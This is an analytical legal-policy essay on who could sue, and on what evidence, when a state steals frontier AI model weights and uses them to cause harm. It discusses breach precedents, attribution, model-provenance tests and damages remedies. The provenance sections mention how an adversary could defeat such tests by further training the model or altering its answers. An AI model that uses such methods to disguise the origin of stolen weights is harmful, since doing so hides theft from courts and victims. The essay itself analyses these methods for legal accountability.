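Courts have accepted several kinds of circumstantial evidence linking data thefts to later fraud. The D.C. Circuit cited *Stollenwerk v. Tri-West* (2007), in which a man who had given the defendant his personal information, and had never suffered identity theft before, became a victim of it six weeks after thieves took the defendant's equipment. In other cases it was enough, at least early in the case, that the fraud required the same kind of information the thief had taken.

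Defendants would have a better chance at trial, where a plaintiff must prove that the breach caused the harm. Judge Thrash ruled only that the Equifax plaintiffs had alleged enough, and left a jury to decide whether other breaches had caused it. Because Equifax settled, most of the plaintiffs didn't have to prove the connection.

At least one judge, after seeing evidence, has left a jury to decide whether the hackers' crime excused the company they breached. Banks and credit unions sued Sonic, an American fast-food chain, over a breach that nobody blamed on a state. Sonic asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that the hackers were a superseding cause. Severson & Werson, a law firm, reports that the judge refused in 2021. The judge applied the Oklahoma test that had defeated claims by victims of the Oklahoma City bombing, but found the evidence in dispute on every part of it. This suggests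 that courts find hacking much easier to foresee than a fertiliser bomb.

### Shareholders and regulators

SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks. Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in one of its updates, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The best-known lawsuits that followed were about what SolarWinds had told investors, not the harm to its customers. The company agreed in 2022 to pay shareholders $26 million. A Delaware judge dismissed another suit, which accused its directors of failing to oversee security.

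The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American investor-protection law, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case. Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* explains that he let the SEC continue its case over a "Security Statement" the company had published, but rejected its attempt to treat weak cybersecurity as a failure of accounting controls. If the SEC had won that point, it could have penalised public companies for poor security even if they had said nothing false.

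The SEC and SolarWinds announced a settlement in principle in July 2025, but it was never finalised, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). That November the SEC permanently dropped the case without obtaining a penalty. The SEC said in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case, so it did not reject the approach itself.

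The SEC has had more success when a company concealed an attack, even a state-sponsored one. In 2018 it fined Yahoo's successor $35 million for waiting about two years to tell investors about the Russian breach, and Yahoo's shareholders separately received $80 million. In 2024 four companies that Russian intelligence had hacked through SolarWinds paid the SEC about $7 million in total for playing down the breaches.

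The closest case to a theft of weights may be the breach at F5, a maker of network equipment. F5 disclosed in October 2025 that hackers working for a state had stolen some of its source code, and shareholders sued within about two months. Source code, like weights, belongs to the company, so customers could not claim that F5 had lost their personal data, but investors could still claim that they had overpaid for their shares.

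An AI developer with public shareholders could face similar claims if it exaggerated its security. But securities law would give it little reason to improve its defenses, because it could avoid liability by describing its weaknesses accurately. Anthropic's admission about advanced state hackers, for example, would make it hard for an investor to claim to have been misled. Damages in these cases also go to shareholders and penalties go to the government, so people harmed through the use of a stolen model would receive nothing from them.

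### Whether the record carries over to stolen weights

Most breach plaintiffs had an existing relationship with the organisation they sued. OPM's employees had given it their life histories to get jobs, and Anthem's customers had given it their medical details. After *McConnell*, a federal appeals court applying Georgia law revived a former employee's suit in *Ramirez v. Paradies Shops* (2023), partly because an employer has a special relationship with the people whose data it demands. Someone poisoned with the help of a stolen model may have no relationship with its developer.

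That difference is smaller in the Equifax case. The plaintiffs said that Equifax generally collected data without people's knowledge or consent, so they had not entrusted it with anything. Judge Thrash based Equifax's duty on the danger it knew about. But Equifax held a file on each of them and could have listed everyone a breach would hurt, whereas an AI developer could not list everyone whom the theft of its model weights would hurt.

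In two suits, the plaintiffs were banks, whose position is closer to that of outsiders. According to *In re Sonic Corp*, the judge found that Sonic owed a duty because its own acts had created a risk of hacking that it knew or should have known about. This resembles the reasoning of Florida's highest court about anthrax and does not require the victim to have trusted the defendant. In *In re Equifax, Inc., Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*, a companion to his ruling on Equifax's consumers, Thrash (2019) let financial institutions continue their suit if the hackers had taken their payment cards, but dismissed those that complained of damage to the credit-reporting system as a whole. A bank harmed only because a stolen model had shaken confidence in encryption would probably face the same objection.

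People harmed with a stolen model would also have some advantages over data-breach plaintiffs. They would have no contract with the developer, so they would not be bound by a class-action waiver like the one that stopped Marriott's guests from suing as a group. Anyone injured in an attack would also have standing without having to argue about future risk. People who only feared an attack after hearing of a theft would still have to make that argument, and *Clapper* suggests that spending money on precautions would rarely give them standing.

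A developer whose model weights are stolen would face pressure to settle later than a company whose users' personal data is stolen. A data breach injures people's privacy immediately, and the company usually has to tell them, so it can face a suit by millions of people within days. Stolen weights injure nobody outside the company until someone uses the model, so the developer might face no claims for years. The claims might then come from people with severe and very different injuries, and judges are less willing to combine such claims into a single class action.

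## Proving who stole the weights and which model did the harm

Someone harmed through the use of a stolen model may have to prove that a lapse by the developer let a thief copy the weights, that a particular person or government was the thief, and that the system that caused the harm ran on those weights. Most evidence of the lapse is in the developer's records. Intelligence agencies usually know most about the thief. Computer scientists can sometimes test whether one model is a copy or descendant of another, a relationship they call model provenance.

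### Claims that do not need the thief's name

A claim for careless storage does not depend on who the thief was. The widow in the Florida anthrax case sued while the sender was still unknown, and the careless defendants in *Merrill Crossings* had to pay even though nobody had identified the gunman.

| Claim | Developer's lapse | Identity of thief or attacker | Match between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
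| Victim against developer, negligence | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Victim against developer, strict liability | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Victim against foreign state, for the attack | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Developer against foreign state, for the theft | Not needed | Needed | Helpful |

An insurance policy that excludes attacks by states can also make the thief's identity decisive.

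In a negligence case, the developer may want to identify the thief more than the victims do, because if it was a leading intelligence service, the developer can argue that better security would not have helped. Victims may do better if the thief remains unknown. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, and an English court let a jury infer carelessness because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone is careless. American courts follow the same principle. A victim could similarly argue that model weights are not normally stolen from a well-run data centre, but that argument fails if the thief could have beaten good defences.

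### Evidence about the thief

Investigators start with technical traces, such as the malicious code, the servers it contacted, the hours the intruders worked and any tools they had used in earlier intrusions. These traces may lead only to a rented machine in a third country. Intelligence agencies can go further with intercepted messages, informants or access to the thief's network. *Bumpy road to a meaningful international law of cyber attribution* notes that the most advanced states no longer find it hard to identify the machines behind an intrusion, but still struggle to identify the people or governments legally responsible. For example, if a private contractor stole the weights and later sold them to a ministry, the ministry might not be responsible for the theft.

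The last step, publicly naming the culprit, is a political decision. A government that knows who did it may stay silent to protect an informant or a trade negotiation. Governments that do accuse one another often publish little evidence. In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, Kristen Eichensehr (2020) accepts that politics may largely determine whether a government makes an accusation, but argues that legal standards should govern the accusations it does make. Eichensehr proposes a rule of international law requiring public accusations against states to include enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate them.

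She designed this rule for disputes between governments, but it would also help courts. A victim's expert could examine the published traces and form an independent opinion, instead of asking a jury to trust an agency. Governments would probably resist publishing evidence, because it often reveals how they obtained it.

Companies and research groups also investigate attacks. In *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, Eichensehr (2019) writes that their accusations are often faster and more detailed than governments' and sometimes cover attacks that governments don't discuss publicly. She would keep this variety of accusers even if states created an international body to attribute attacks. Private investigators also have an advantage in lawsuits because they can usually testify and answer questions about their methods, which serving intelligence officers often cannot do.

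### What an American court would admit

A plaintiff in a civil case must show that a claim is more likely true than not. That standard is lower than the one for criminal guilt, and may also be lower than the one an intelligence agency applies before making a confident public accusation. But a jury can consider only evidence that the rules of evidence allow. Most states have rules close to the federal ones described here.

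Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert may give an opinion if it rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Since 2023 the rule has expressly required the side calling the expert to show that these conditions are more likely than not met. Judges ask, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. A judge would probably admit testimony from an analyst who compared the thief's code with code from earlier attacks, but probably not from one who relied on a classified briefing that the other side could not see.

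Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. A government report that blames a country is hearsay, but Rule 803(8) makes an exception in civil cases for factual findings from a legally authorised investigation. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the exception covers an investigator's conclusions as well as the bare facts. The opponent can still keep the report out by showing that it is untrustworthy, for instance because the agency had a political motive or gave no basis for its findings. An indictment is less useful because a grand jury needs only probable cause to issue one, and judges generally treat it as an accusation, not as evidence.

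The government can also withhold evidence under the state secrets privilege, even when it is not a party to the case. In the leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it because the aircraft had been testing secret equipment. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Court let the government refuse to confirm that the CIA had run a secret prison in Poland, although a European court had already found that the CIA had done so. American agencies would therefore not have to confirm press reports naming the country that stole a model.

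The state secrets privilege could end a case as well as weaken it. Several federal appeals courts will dismiss a claim if the defendant has a valid defence that it cannot present without the secret evidence. A developer might argue that a classified warning would prove the thief used a technique nobody could have stopped. Victims reduce this danger by relying on the developer's own access records and security reports, which are not usually state secrets.

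### Why victims can rarely sue the foreign state

The developer's liability would matter less if victims could sue the state that attacked them. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act bars suits against foreign states in American courts unless one of its exceptions applies. The exception for torts covers injury, death and damage to property in the United States.

An Ethiopian-born activist tested that exception by suing the Ethiopian government, which he blamed for infecting his home computer with FinSpy, a commercial surveillance program. According to Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2017), he had received political asylum in the 1990s, later became an American citizen, and sued under a pseudonym. Justia's *Doe v. Republic of Ethiopia* (2017) reports that the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of his claims under the federal Wiretap Act and Maryland privacy law. Judge Karen Henderson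 wrote in *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* that the exception applies only to a wrong that occurs entirely in the United States. The activist and his computer were in Maryland, but as Lawfare explains, the alleged hackers had plotted, programmed and sent the attack from abroad.

Most thefts of weights by a foreign state, and most attacks with a stolen model, would fail the same test. The test would be easier to meet if a spy carried a storage drive out of a Californian data centre, because more of the wrong would have happened on American soil. In *Letelier v. Chile* (1980), a federal judge let families sue over a car bomb that killed two people in Washington, although the plot began in Chile. But the exception also excludes acts that involve a government's policy choices. The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, relied on that limit in *Broidy Capital Management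 v. Qatar* (2020) when it held Qatar immune from claims that it had hacked an American businessman's e-mail.

Two separate exceptions to foreign states' immunity from suit cover terrorism. One applies only to countries on the State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism, which includes Iran and North Korea but not China or Russia. The other, which Congress added in 2016, covers physical injury in the United States from international terrorism, wherever the state's own wrongful act took place, but excludes acts of war. It might cover a poisoning meant to terrorise a city, but it would not cover a covert attack on a bank's encryption.

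### Matching models when the weights are available

Investigators can match a model to its source most reliably if they obtain the suspect's weights, for example from a captured server or a leak. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) builds on the fact that developers set a model's weights at random before training. Each layer of the model contains thousands of small processing units in an arbitrary order, so there is no reason for unit 7 in one model to resemble unit 7 in another that began from different random numbers. If somebody copied the first model and trained it further, unit 7 in the copy will still tend to resemble unit 7 in the original.

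The test follows from this:

1. Take the same layer from both models and list the weights that belong to each unit.
2. Pair every unit in the first model with one in the second, so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall.
3. Check how closely the pairing reproduces the original order, with unit 7 opposite unit 7, unit 8 opposite unit 8, and so on.
4. Calculate how often chance alone would produce an order at least that close, and combine the results from all the layers.

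The final figure is a p-value, the probability of a match at least this strong if the models were unrelated. The researchers tested all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design and identified all 69 related pairs. In two of the three tests, the p-values for the related pairs were too small for the software to represent. Llemma still unmistakably matched its ancestor, Meta's Llama 2, after training on another 750 billion tokens (fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word), which was 37.5% of the training Llama 2 had originally received.

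To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different random starting points, and the tests correctly identified them as unrelated. A second version of the test can compare models with different designs, and it still detected a copy when the researchers tried to disguise it. It lacks the first version's mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs it gave low values about as often as expected by chance.

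A test for whether one model derives from another showed that the leaked Mistral model, which RAND counted among the known leaks, descended from Llama 2. Mistral's chief executive had already acknowledged this and said that an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked the model. A match between two models establishes which model the copy came from, but not whose carelessness let it out. Someone hurt by a stolen copy would still have to show that it came from the developer's servers and not from a customer, a data centre company or a government laboratory.

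### Matching models from their answers

If investigators can't obtain a suspect model's weights but can query it, they can compare its answers with those of the model it may have come from. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether the two models' outputs are more alike than outputs from unrelated models. In trials on over 600 models, their method was right 90% to 95% of the time when it identified one model as derived from another, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models.

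Those figures depend partly on how many of the tested models were descendants. Suppose a test finds 80% of true copies and wrongly flags 5% of unrelated models, and an investigator applies it to 1,000 models, of which 20 are copies. It will flag 16 copies and 49 unrelated models, so a flagged model has only a 25% chance of being a copy, which would not satisfy a civil court. If other evidence had already made copying as likely as not, the same result would raise the probability to 94%. A victim would therefore need an independent reason to suspect the model, such as an intercepted message or a leaked document.

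Comparing models' answers can also mislead investigators about whether one model was derived from another. Zhu and colleagues found that two unrelated models gave answers closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama did, even though CodeLlama is descended from Llama 2.

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by using the order of a model's training documents. Developers usually shuffle the documents at random, and a model tends to memorize the later ones slightly better. The investigator takes documents from the developer's training records, measures how well the suspect model predicts each one, and checks whether it predicts the later ones better. Because the order was random, an unrelated model could show that pattern only by chance.

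The researchers tried the test on more than 40 models made by further training public models. In all but six cases the p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million. The test still worked on a model that had been trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, with a p-value below 1 in 10,000, but this required 256 million tokens of queries. The test also suggested that the documentation of a model popular with researchers named the wrong training data. The researchers obtained low p-values even when they simulated a service that returned only text, not its internal probabilities.

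This test needs the developer's record of its training order. *Stemma* (2026), a later method, needs the original model's internal probabilities. Victims suing the developer would need a court order to get these, because the developer would have little reason to help them. *Stemma* also assumes that whoever runs the suspect model has not altered its responses to the test questions, but a hostile government might well alter them.

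A judge applying Rule 702 would probably admit a weight comparison by a competent expert, since its error rate is known and others can repeat it. Opposing lawyers would point out that these studies used much smaller models than those a state would most want to steal. The tests that relied on models' answers used models with at most 12 billion weights, though the weight comparison also included a few with 70 billion.

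### A model on secret servers

An intelligence service would probably run a stolen model on its own computers, where no outsider could inspect the weights or query the model. Victims would have only the evidence the attack left behind, such as fraudulent e-mails, a ransom note or a malicious program.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested how much they could learn from text alone. Their first method looks for phrases that a model repeats from its training documents and checks when those documents appeared in training. For an unmodified model, the method needed 1.28 million tokens of text, roughly ten novels, to reach a median p-value of 0.025. After 43% more training, even 19.2 million tokens did not produce a significant result.

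Their second method repeats the last part of the original model's training several times, reshuffling the documents each time, and then checks whether the suspicious text fits the original better than it fits the retrained versions. With tiny models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 1 in 1,000. The method stopped working once the suspect model had been trained further, even on just 1% of the original number of documents. With an unmodified model of 7 billion weights, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.0014, but the results varied widely.

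A long e-mail might contain 640 tokens, so the second method could help if a thief used the unchanged model to write messages. A state that adapted the model would probably defeat both methods without trying to. Nobody has shown that either method works on a malicious program or the design of a pathogen.

In most such cases, victims would need a defector, a captured computer or a government willing to disclose what its spies had learned. They might instead argue that only one developer's model was capable of the attack. This argument would be persuasive soon after that model appeared, but much less so once other models could do the same. The state might also have used the developer's ordinary service through a false account, in which case the theft would not have caused the harm.

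### The distillation disputes of 2026

For much of 2026, American developers and officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which does not require taking the weights. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in a letter to Congress on 12 February. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July, researchers challenged American claims that Moonshot had copied others' work for its Kimi K3 model, citing a lack of evidence, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026).

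The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six firms and listed the American models that several of them had used. The agencies alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The next day China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation "baseless and without legal basis" and described distillation as common practice, according to the translation in the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The state-run Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* objected that the agencies had "provided no evidence". On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot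 of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

The agencies' advisory would be open to attack in court. It dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet its list of source models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025. This may be a mistake about dates, but a defence lawyer would use it to argue that the findings were too unreliable to admit under Rule 803(8). The advisory also says that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence agencies normally use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80%, which would just satisfy a civil court. But a claim against China would need evidence that the government directed the companies' conduct, not only that it knew about it.

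Developers can prove part of a distillation claim from their own records, which show who queried their models and what they asked, but not what a rival did with the answers. Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights, so anyone can inspect them. But in their test, Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its source, because its training began from its own random weights. The test could therefore show that Kimi K3 was not a stolen copy of a particular model, but not whether Moonshot had distilled that model.

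These disputes would also give a developer a ready defence against victims of a weight theft. If a foreign model answered questions much as the developer's did, the developer could say that the foreign model's owner had distilled its model and never had the weights. The developer's published accusations of distillation would support that explanation. Comparing the two models' weights would settle the point, but comparing their answers might not. The test based on training order would help less than it seems, because a distilled model could in principle inherit traces of that order from its teacher.

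### Records made before a theft

Developers could make all three facts easier to prove by keeping better records. Logs of who opened the weights and how much data left the network would help show how and when the thief got in. Developers would have to keep these logs for several years, because intelligence services often remain undetected for that long. If developers also dated every saved version of a model, a recovered copy that exactly matched one version would show the earliest possible date of the theft.

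A developer could also put a different hidden mark in each copy of its model. If it sent one copy to a government laboratory and another to a data centre, finding the laboratory's mark in a recovered model would show that the thief took it from the laboratory. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that such marks require changes to the model and that further training often destroys them. Their own test works on an unchanged model but requires an honest record of the order of the training data.

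Registration would let experts confirm after an attack that the developer had not rewritten its records. Before anyone used the model, the developer would calculate a hash of its weights and another of its training record. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An independent registry would store the hashes with the date. It would hold nothing worth stealing, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. American courts already accept hashes as a way to authenticate copied files. The developer could limit what it disclosed by releasing only part of the training record. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest releasing the order in which the model saw its Wikipedia articles.

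Registration costs almost nothing compared with training a model, and it could help a developer prove that a rival stole its work. The same records would also help victims sue the developer, so some companies may prefer not to keep them. Courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but usually not for failing to create it in the first place.

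## Who could sue, and for how much

A victim who proved that a stolen model caused a loss might still recover nothing. American courts readily award damages for injuries and property damage, but they are reluctant to award them for lost income alone and rarely award them for harm that a whole population shares.

| Harm | Who could probably sue the developer | What they could recover | What would usually go uncompensated |
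|---|---|---|---|
| Physical attack | The injured, families of the dead, owners of damaged property | Medical bills, lost earnings, pain and suffering, repairs | Nearby businesses' lost trade |
| Cyberattack | Owners of damaged computers or equipment | Repairs, and income lost during them | Losses of customers and suppliers |
| Surveillance, repression or propaganda | People whom the foreign state physically hurt | Damages for their injuries | Lost privacy and liberty, distorted elections |
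| Shift in military or economic advantage | Nobody, ordinarily | Nothing | The whole loss |

### Injury, damage and lost income

Suppose a foreign government uses a stolen model to poison a city's water. Survivors could claim for medical bills, lost earnings, and pain and suffering. Families of the dead could claim for lost financial support and, in most states, loss of companionship. The owner of a hotel that stood empty for months would probably get nothing. Under the rule against recovery for pure economic loss, a careless defendant does not have to pay for lost money unless the loss follows from an injury to the plaintiff or damage to the plaintiff's property.

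Ramakrishnan cites *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), in which a dry dock company carelessly damaged a steamboat's propeller. The company hiring the boat lost the use of it during the repairs, but could not recover its losses from the dry dock company because the propeller belonged to someone else.

In 2019, California's highest court applied the same rule to a natural gas leak that had lasted months and driven people near Los Angeles from their homes. About 50,000 plaintiffs sued over personal and property damage, Courthouse News reports, while seven businesses sued over lost profits. Cuéllar, in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, noted that none of the businesses alleged injury or property damage. According to Justia's summary of *Southern California Gas Leak Co. v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2019), the court held that the gas company had no duty to guard against purely economic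 losses. The court makes an exception for plaintiffs with a special relationship to the defendant, such as the intended beneficiary of a contract, but a developer has no such relationship with a stranger. Midpage's *S. Cal. Gas Co. v. Superior Court of L. A. Cnty* (2019) lists similar rulings from New York, after a collapse in Manhattan, and from a federal appeals court, after a chemical spill.

The rule would exclude much of the damage from a large cyberattack. NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017, wiped computers at companies such as the shipping group Maersk. Such a company could argue that the attack damaged its property and claim the income it lost as a result, although courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance cases, about whether lost data counts as property damage. Its customers, whose computers still worked but whose deliveries stopped, would have lost only money. The economists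 Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva found that the disruption multiplied the initial fall in profits about fourfold as it spread from the companies NotPetya hit to their customers, so most of the loss could fall on companies with no claim.

People cheated out of their savings by a stolen model would have the same difficulty. Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes" and wants courts to recognise a new duty to take care not to create and release AI agents that commit fraud. He rejects a general duty not to enable other people's frauds, because it could make anyone who taught a future criminal to program liable. A thief who orders a stolen model to defraud pensioners is committing the fraud himself, so even under the new duty his victims might have no claim against the developer.

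### Victims abroad

Police could use a stolen model to read millions of messages and identify dissidents. A dissident they beat has suffered a physical injury. One they only imprison has a weaker claim because, as Ramakrishnan explains, most common-law courts protect liberty against intentional interference but not against carelessness. Negligence law also allows claims for emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. Someone who read propaganda has usually lost nothing that a court could value.

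An American judge can dismiss a foreigner's suit if a court elsewhere is much better placed to hear it. American courts dismissed the claims over the 1984 Bhopal gas leak, which killed thousands, even though an American company owned just over half of the business that ran the plant. The dissident has a better reason to sue in the United States than the Bhopal victims did, because his home courts belong to the government that persecuted him. But Tran (2026) points out in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that a court may apply the law of the place where the harm occurred, and that standards of compensation differ widely between countries. The same injury could therefore cost the developer much less in one country than in another.

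### Suits by state attorneys general

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares, such as the right to clean air. A private person can usually sue over one only if their harm differs in kind from everyone else's, so the New York businesses lost on this ground too. A state attorney general does not have to show such harm. After the California gas leak, suits by the attorney general and local governments led to a $119.5 million settlement, which did not replace the businesses' lost profits.

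States also used public nuisance against companies that made and sold opioid painkillers, and obtained settlements worth tens of billions of dollars. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because a manufacturer does not control its product after selling it. A developer has no control over a stolen copy either, so an attorney general might do better to sue before a theft and argue that badly guarded weights threaten the public. Judges can order a defendant to prevent a threatened nuisance, but they usually want strong evidence that the harm is coming, and nobody knows how likely a theft is.

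After an attack, a state could try to recover its own costs, but courts in many states do not let public bodies recover the cost of police and fire services from a careless defendant unless a statute allows it. An attorney general could also seek penalties from a developer that had misled its customers about security, even if no attack had occurred.

### Why a shift in power has no ordinary plaintiff

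A rival country might use a stolen model to design better missiles, or to help its companies cut costs and take business from American ones. American taxpayers would have to pay for stronger defences, but federal courts do not hear complaints that all citizens share equally. The American companies' lost sales would be pure economic loss. The developer could sue the thief for taking its trade secrets, but only over its own losses.

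The federal government may need a new statute to sue over weight theft. In *United States v. Standard Oil* (1947), the Supreme Court refused to let the government recover a soldier's hospital costs and wages from the owner of the truck that injured him, because Congress had not created such a claim. If Congress created one for weight theft, a judge would have to put a dollar value on a change in the military balance, and the government would have to reveal in court how the theft had weakened the United States.

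### Putting a figure on the harm

American agencies use the value of a statistical life to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The current version of the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts this at $14.2 million in 2025 prices. The figure reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Agencies have disagreed about whether children should count for more. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has withdrawn its practice of valuing children's lives at twice the adult figure (Federal Register, 2026).

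Courts seldom use the value of a statistical life to set damages. They base awards on what the victim would have earned and what the family has lost, which usually comes to less. The September 11 Victim Compensation Fund used a similar method. For each death, it calculated lost earnings from the victim's age and income, added $250,000 for the death and $100,000 for a spouse and each dependant, and subtracted life insurance and similar payments. Families received about $2 million on average, with awards ranging from $250,000 to $7.1 million. The average is a little under $4 million in 2025 prices, or about a quarter of the value of a statistical life.

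That gap could change the hypothetical developer's decision. If the $50 billion loss to outsiders came entirely from about 3,500 deaths, and courts awarded a quarter of that value, the extra security would save the developer $125 million a year in damages and $20 million of its own losses. The total of $145 million is less than the $300 million the security would cost, so the developer would not buy it. Juries can award far more than the fund did, especially for pain and suffering, so the gap would vary from case to case.

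Estimates of financial damage are rougher. The best-known estimate for NotPetya, $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment, which a former homeland security adviser confirmed to a journalist in 2018. The White House appears never to have published the calculation. Six large companies, including the drug maker Merck, reported losses that add up to about $2.3 billion, so most of the total rests on guesses about other victims' losses. A court would need each plaintiff's own accounts to calculate damages.

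### What the theft added

A developer owes damages only for harm that would not have happened without the theft. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an electric wire and died of the shock. New Hampshire's highest court said that if he would otherwise have fallen to his death, the electricity company owed almost nothing for his lost future. A developer could similarly argue that the foreign state that stole its weights would soon have had an equally capable model anyway.

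The state might have got a model with published weights for free. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that the best such models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Suppose a state's attacks with a stolen model caused $6 billion in damage a year, an invented figure, and the state would otherwise have begun the same attacks four months later with a published model. The theft added only the first four months of damage, or $2 billion. A victim of an attack in the second month could claim in full, unless the developer showed that the state would have attacked the same victim later. A victim of an attack in the sixth month would probably lose, because by then the state could have used the published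 model.

There are several reasons why $2 billion may be too low:

- Public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two, according to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. A gap of nearly eight months would raise the figure to nearly $4 billion.
- A thief may take a model months before its developer releases it.
- A published model can match a closed one on average and still be worse at the ability the thief wanted, such as finding flaws in software.
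- Early attacks may do more damage, because defenders have not yet used a similar model to find and repair their own weaknesses.
- If the state steals each new model as it appears, it keeps its lead, and the extra harm continues after the four months are over.

The figure could also be too high. If the state's own laboratories were only two months behind, the theft added $1 billion. The developer would probably have to produce the evidence for this, and a foreign government is unlikely to help.

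### Alternatives to proving each case

Several remedies would reduce what victims have to prove or would not depend on victims' claims. The table shows how much the extra security would save the hypothetical developer under each remedy, not counting the $20 million of its own losses. The developer will buy the security only if this saving exceeds $280 million. The figures assume that every theft is discovered, that the developer can pay, and that the remedy covers the whole $50 billion.

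| Remedy | Harms it could reach | Saving, millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Liability by market share, among five equal developers | Injury and property damage | 100 |
| Liability in proportion to probability | Injury and property damage | 500 |
| Compensation fund paid for by taxpayers | Losses of identifiable victims, including lost income | 0 |
| Compensation fund paid for equally by five developers | Losses of identifiable victims, including lost income | 100 |
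| Fixed penalty of $10 billion per theft | All four kinds | 100 |
| Yearly charge matched to the developer's own risk | All four kinds | 500 |

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let women recover from several manufacturers of the drug DES according to each one's share of the market, a rule known as market-share liability. The women had developed cancer decades after their mothers took DES during pregnancy, and they could not tell which company had made the pills. If thieves took models from several developers, someone hurt by one of the copies might ask a court to apply the same rule. But AI models are not identical to one another, as DES pills chemically were. New York's highest court gave a similar reason when it refused to apply market-share liability to guns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). Dividing the loss by market share would also make careful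 developers pay for harm caused by careless ones.

Proportional liability gives developers a better incentive than the ordinary standard of proof. Suppose ten attacks each cost $1 billion and each has a 30% chance of having involved a stolen model. Under the ordinary standard, the developer pays nothing. Under a proportional rule, it pays $300 million for each attack, or $3 billion in total, which is the harm its model probably did. Courts would still need evidence for the 30%, and the economic loss rule would still apply.

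A statute can create a fund that pays for losses the courts exclude, such as a hotel's lost income from empty rooms. Tran questions whether public money should support a private technology that, unlike vaccination, may not provide a clear public good. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) defends a layer of government insurance above private insurance and reports that the US government has made a modest profit from its nuclear scheme.

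Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that other AI developers pay whatever damages the responsible developer cannot, which would give each a reason to watch its rivals. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, but the measures Friedman suggests (computing power, model size and revenue) don't show how well a developer guards its weights. The others would normally pay only after the responsible developer had run out of money, but he allows exceptions, partly because a failed company's assets could end up with a foreign competitor. He concedes that his plan would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable.

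A fixed penalty would apply to any confirmed theft, even if the thief used the model only for spying or weapons research. The penalty would have to be at least $28 billion to change the hypothetical developer's decision, because the extra security prevents a theft in only one year out of a hundred. If half of all thefts stayed secret, the penalty would have to be twice as large. Such a penalty would also give developers a strong reason not to look for thefts. Congress could lower it for developers that reported promptly and raise it sharply for those that concealed a theft. A single penalty for all models would be too low for the most dangerous and too high for the rest, so the penalty would have to rise with the model's capabilities.

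A charge on risk avoids the problem of hidden thefts because the developer pays before anything happens. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers a fee for each large training run. In return, the government would cover disasters that private insurers could not. Trout thinks a known fee would give developers a clearer signal than punitive damages for near misses. A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would be surveyed on how likely it was.

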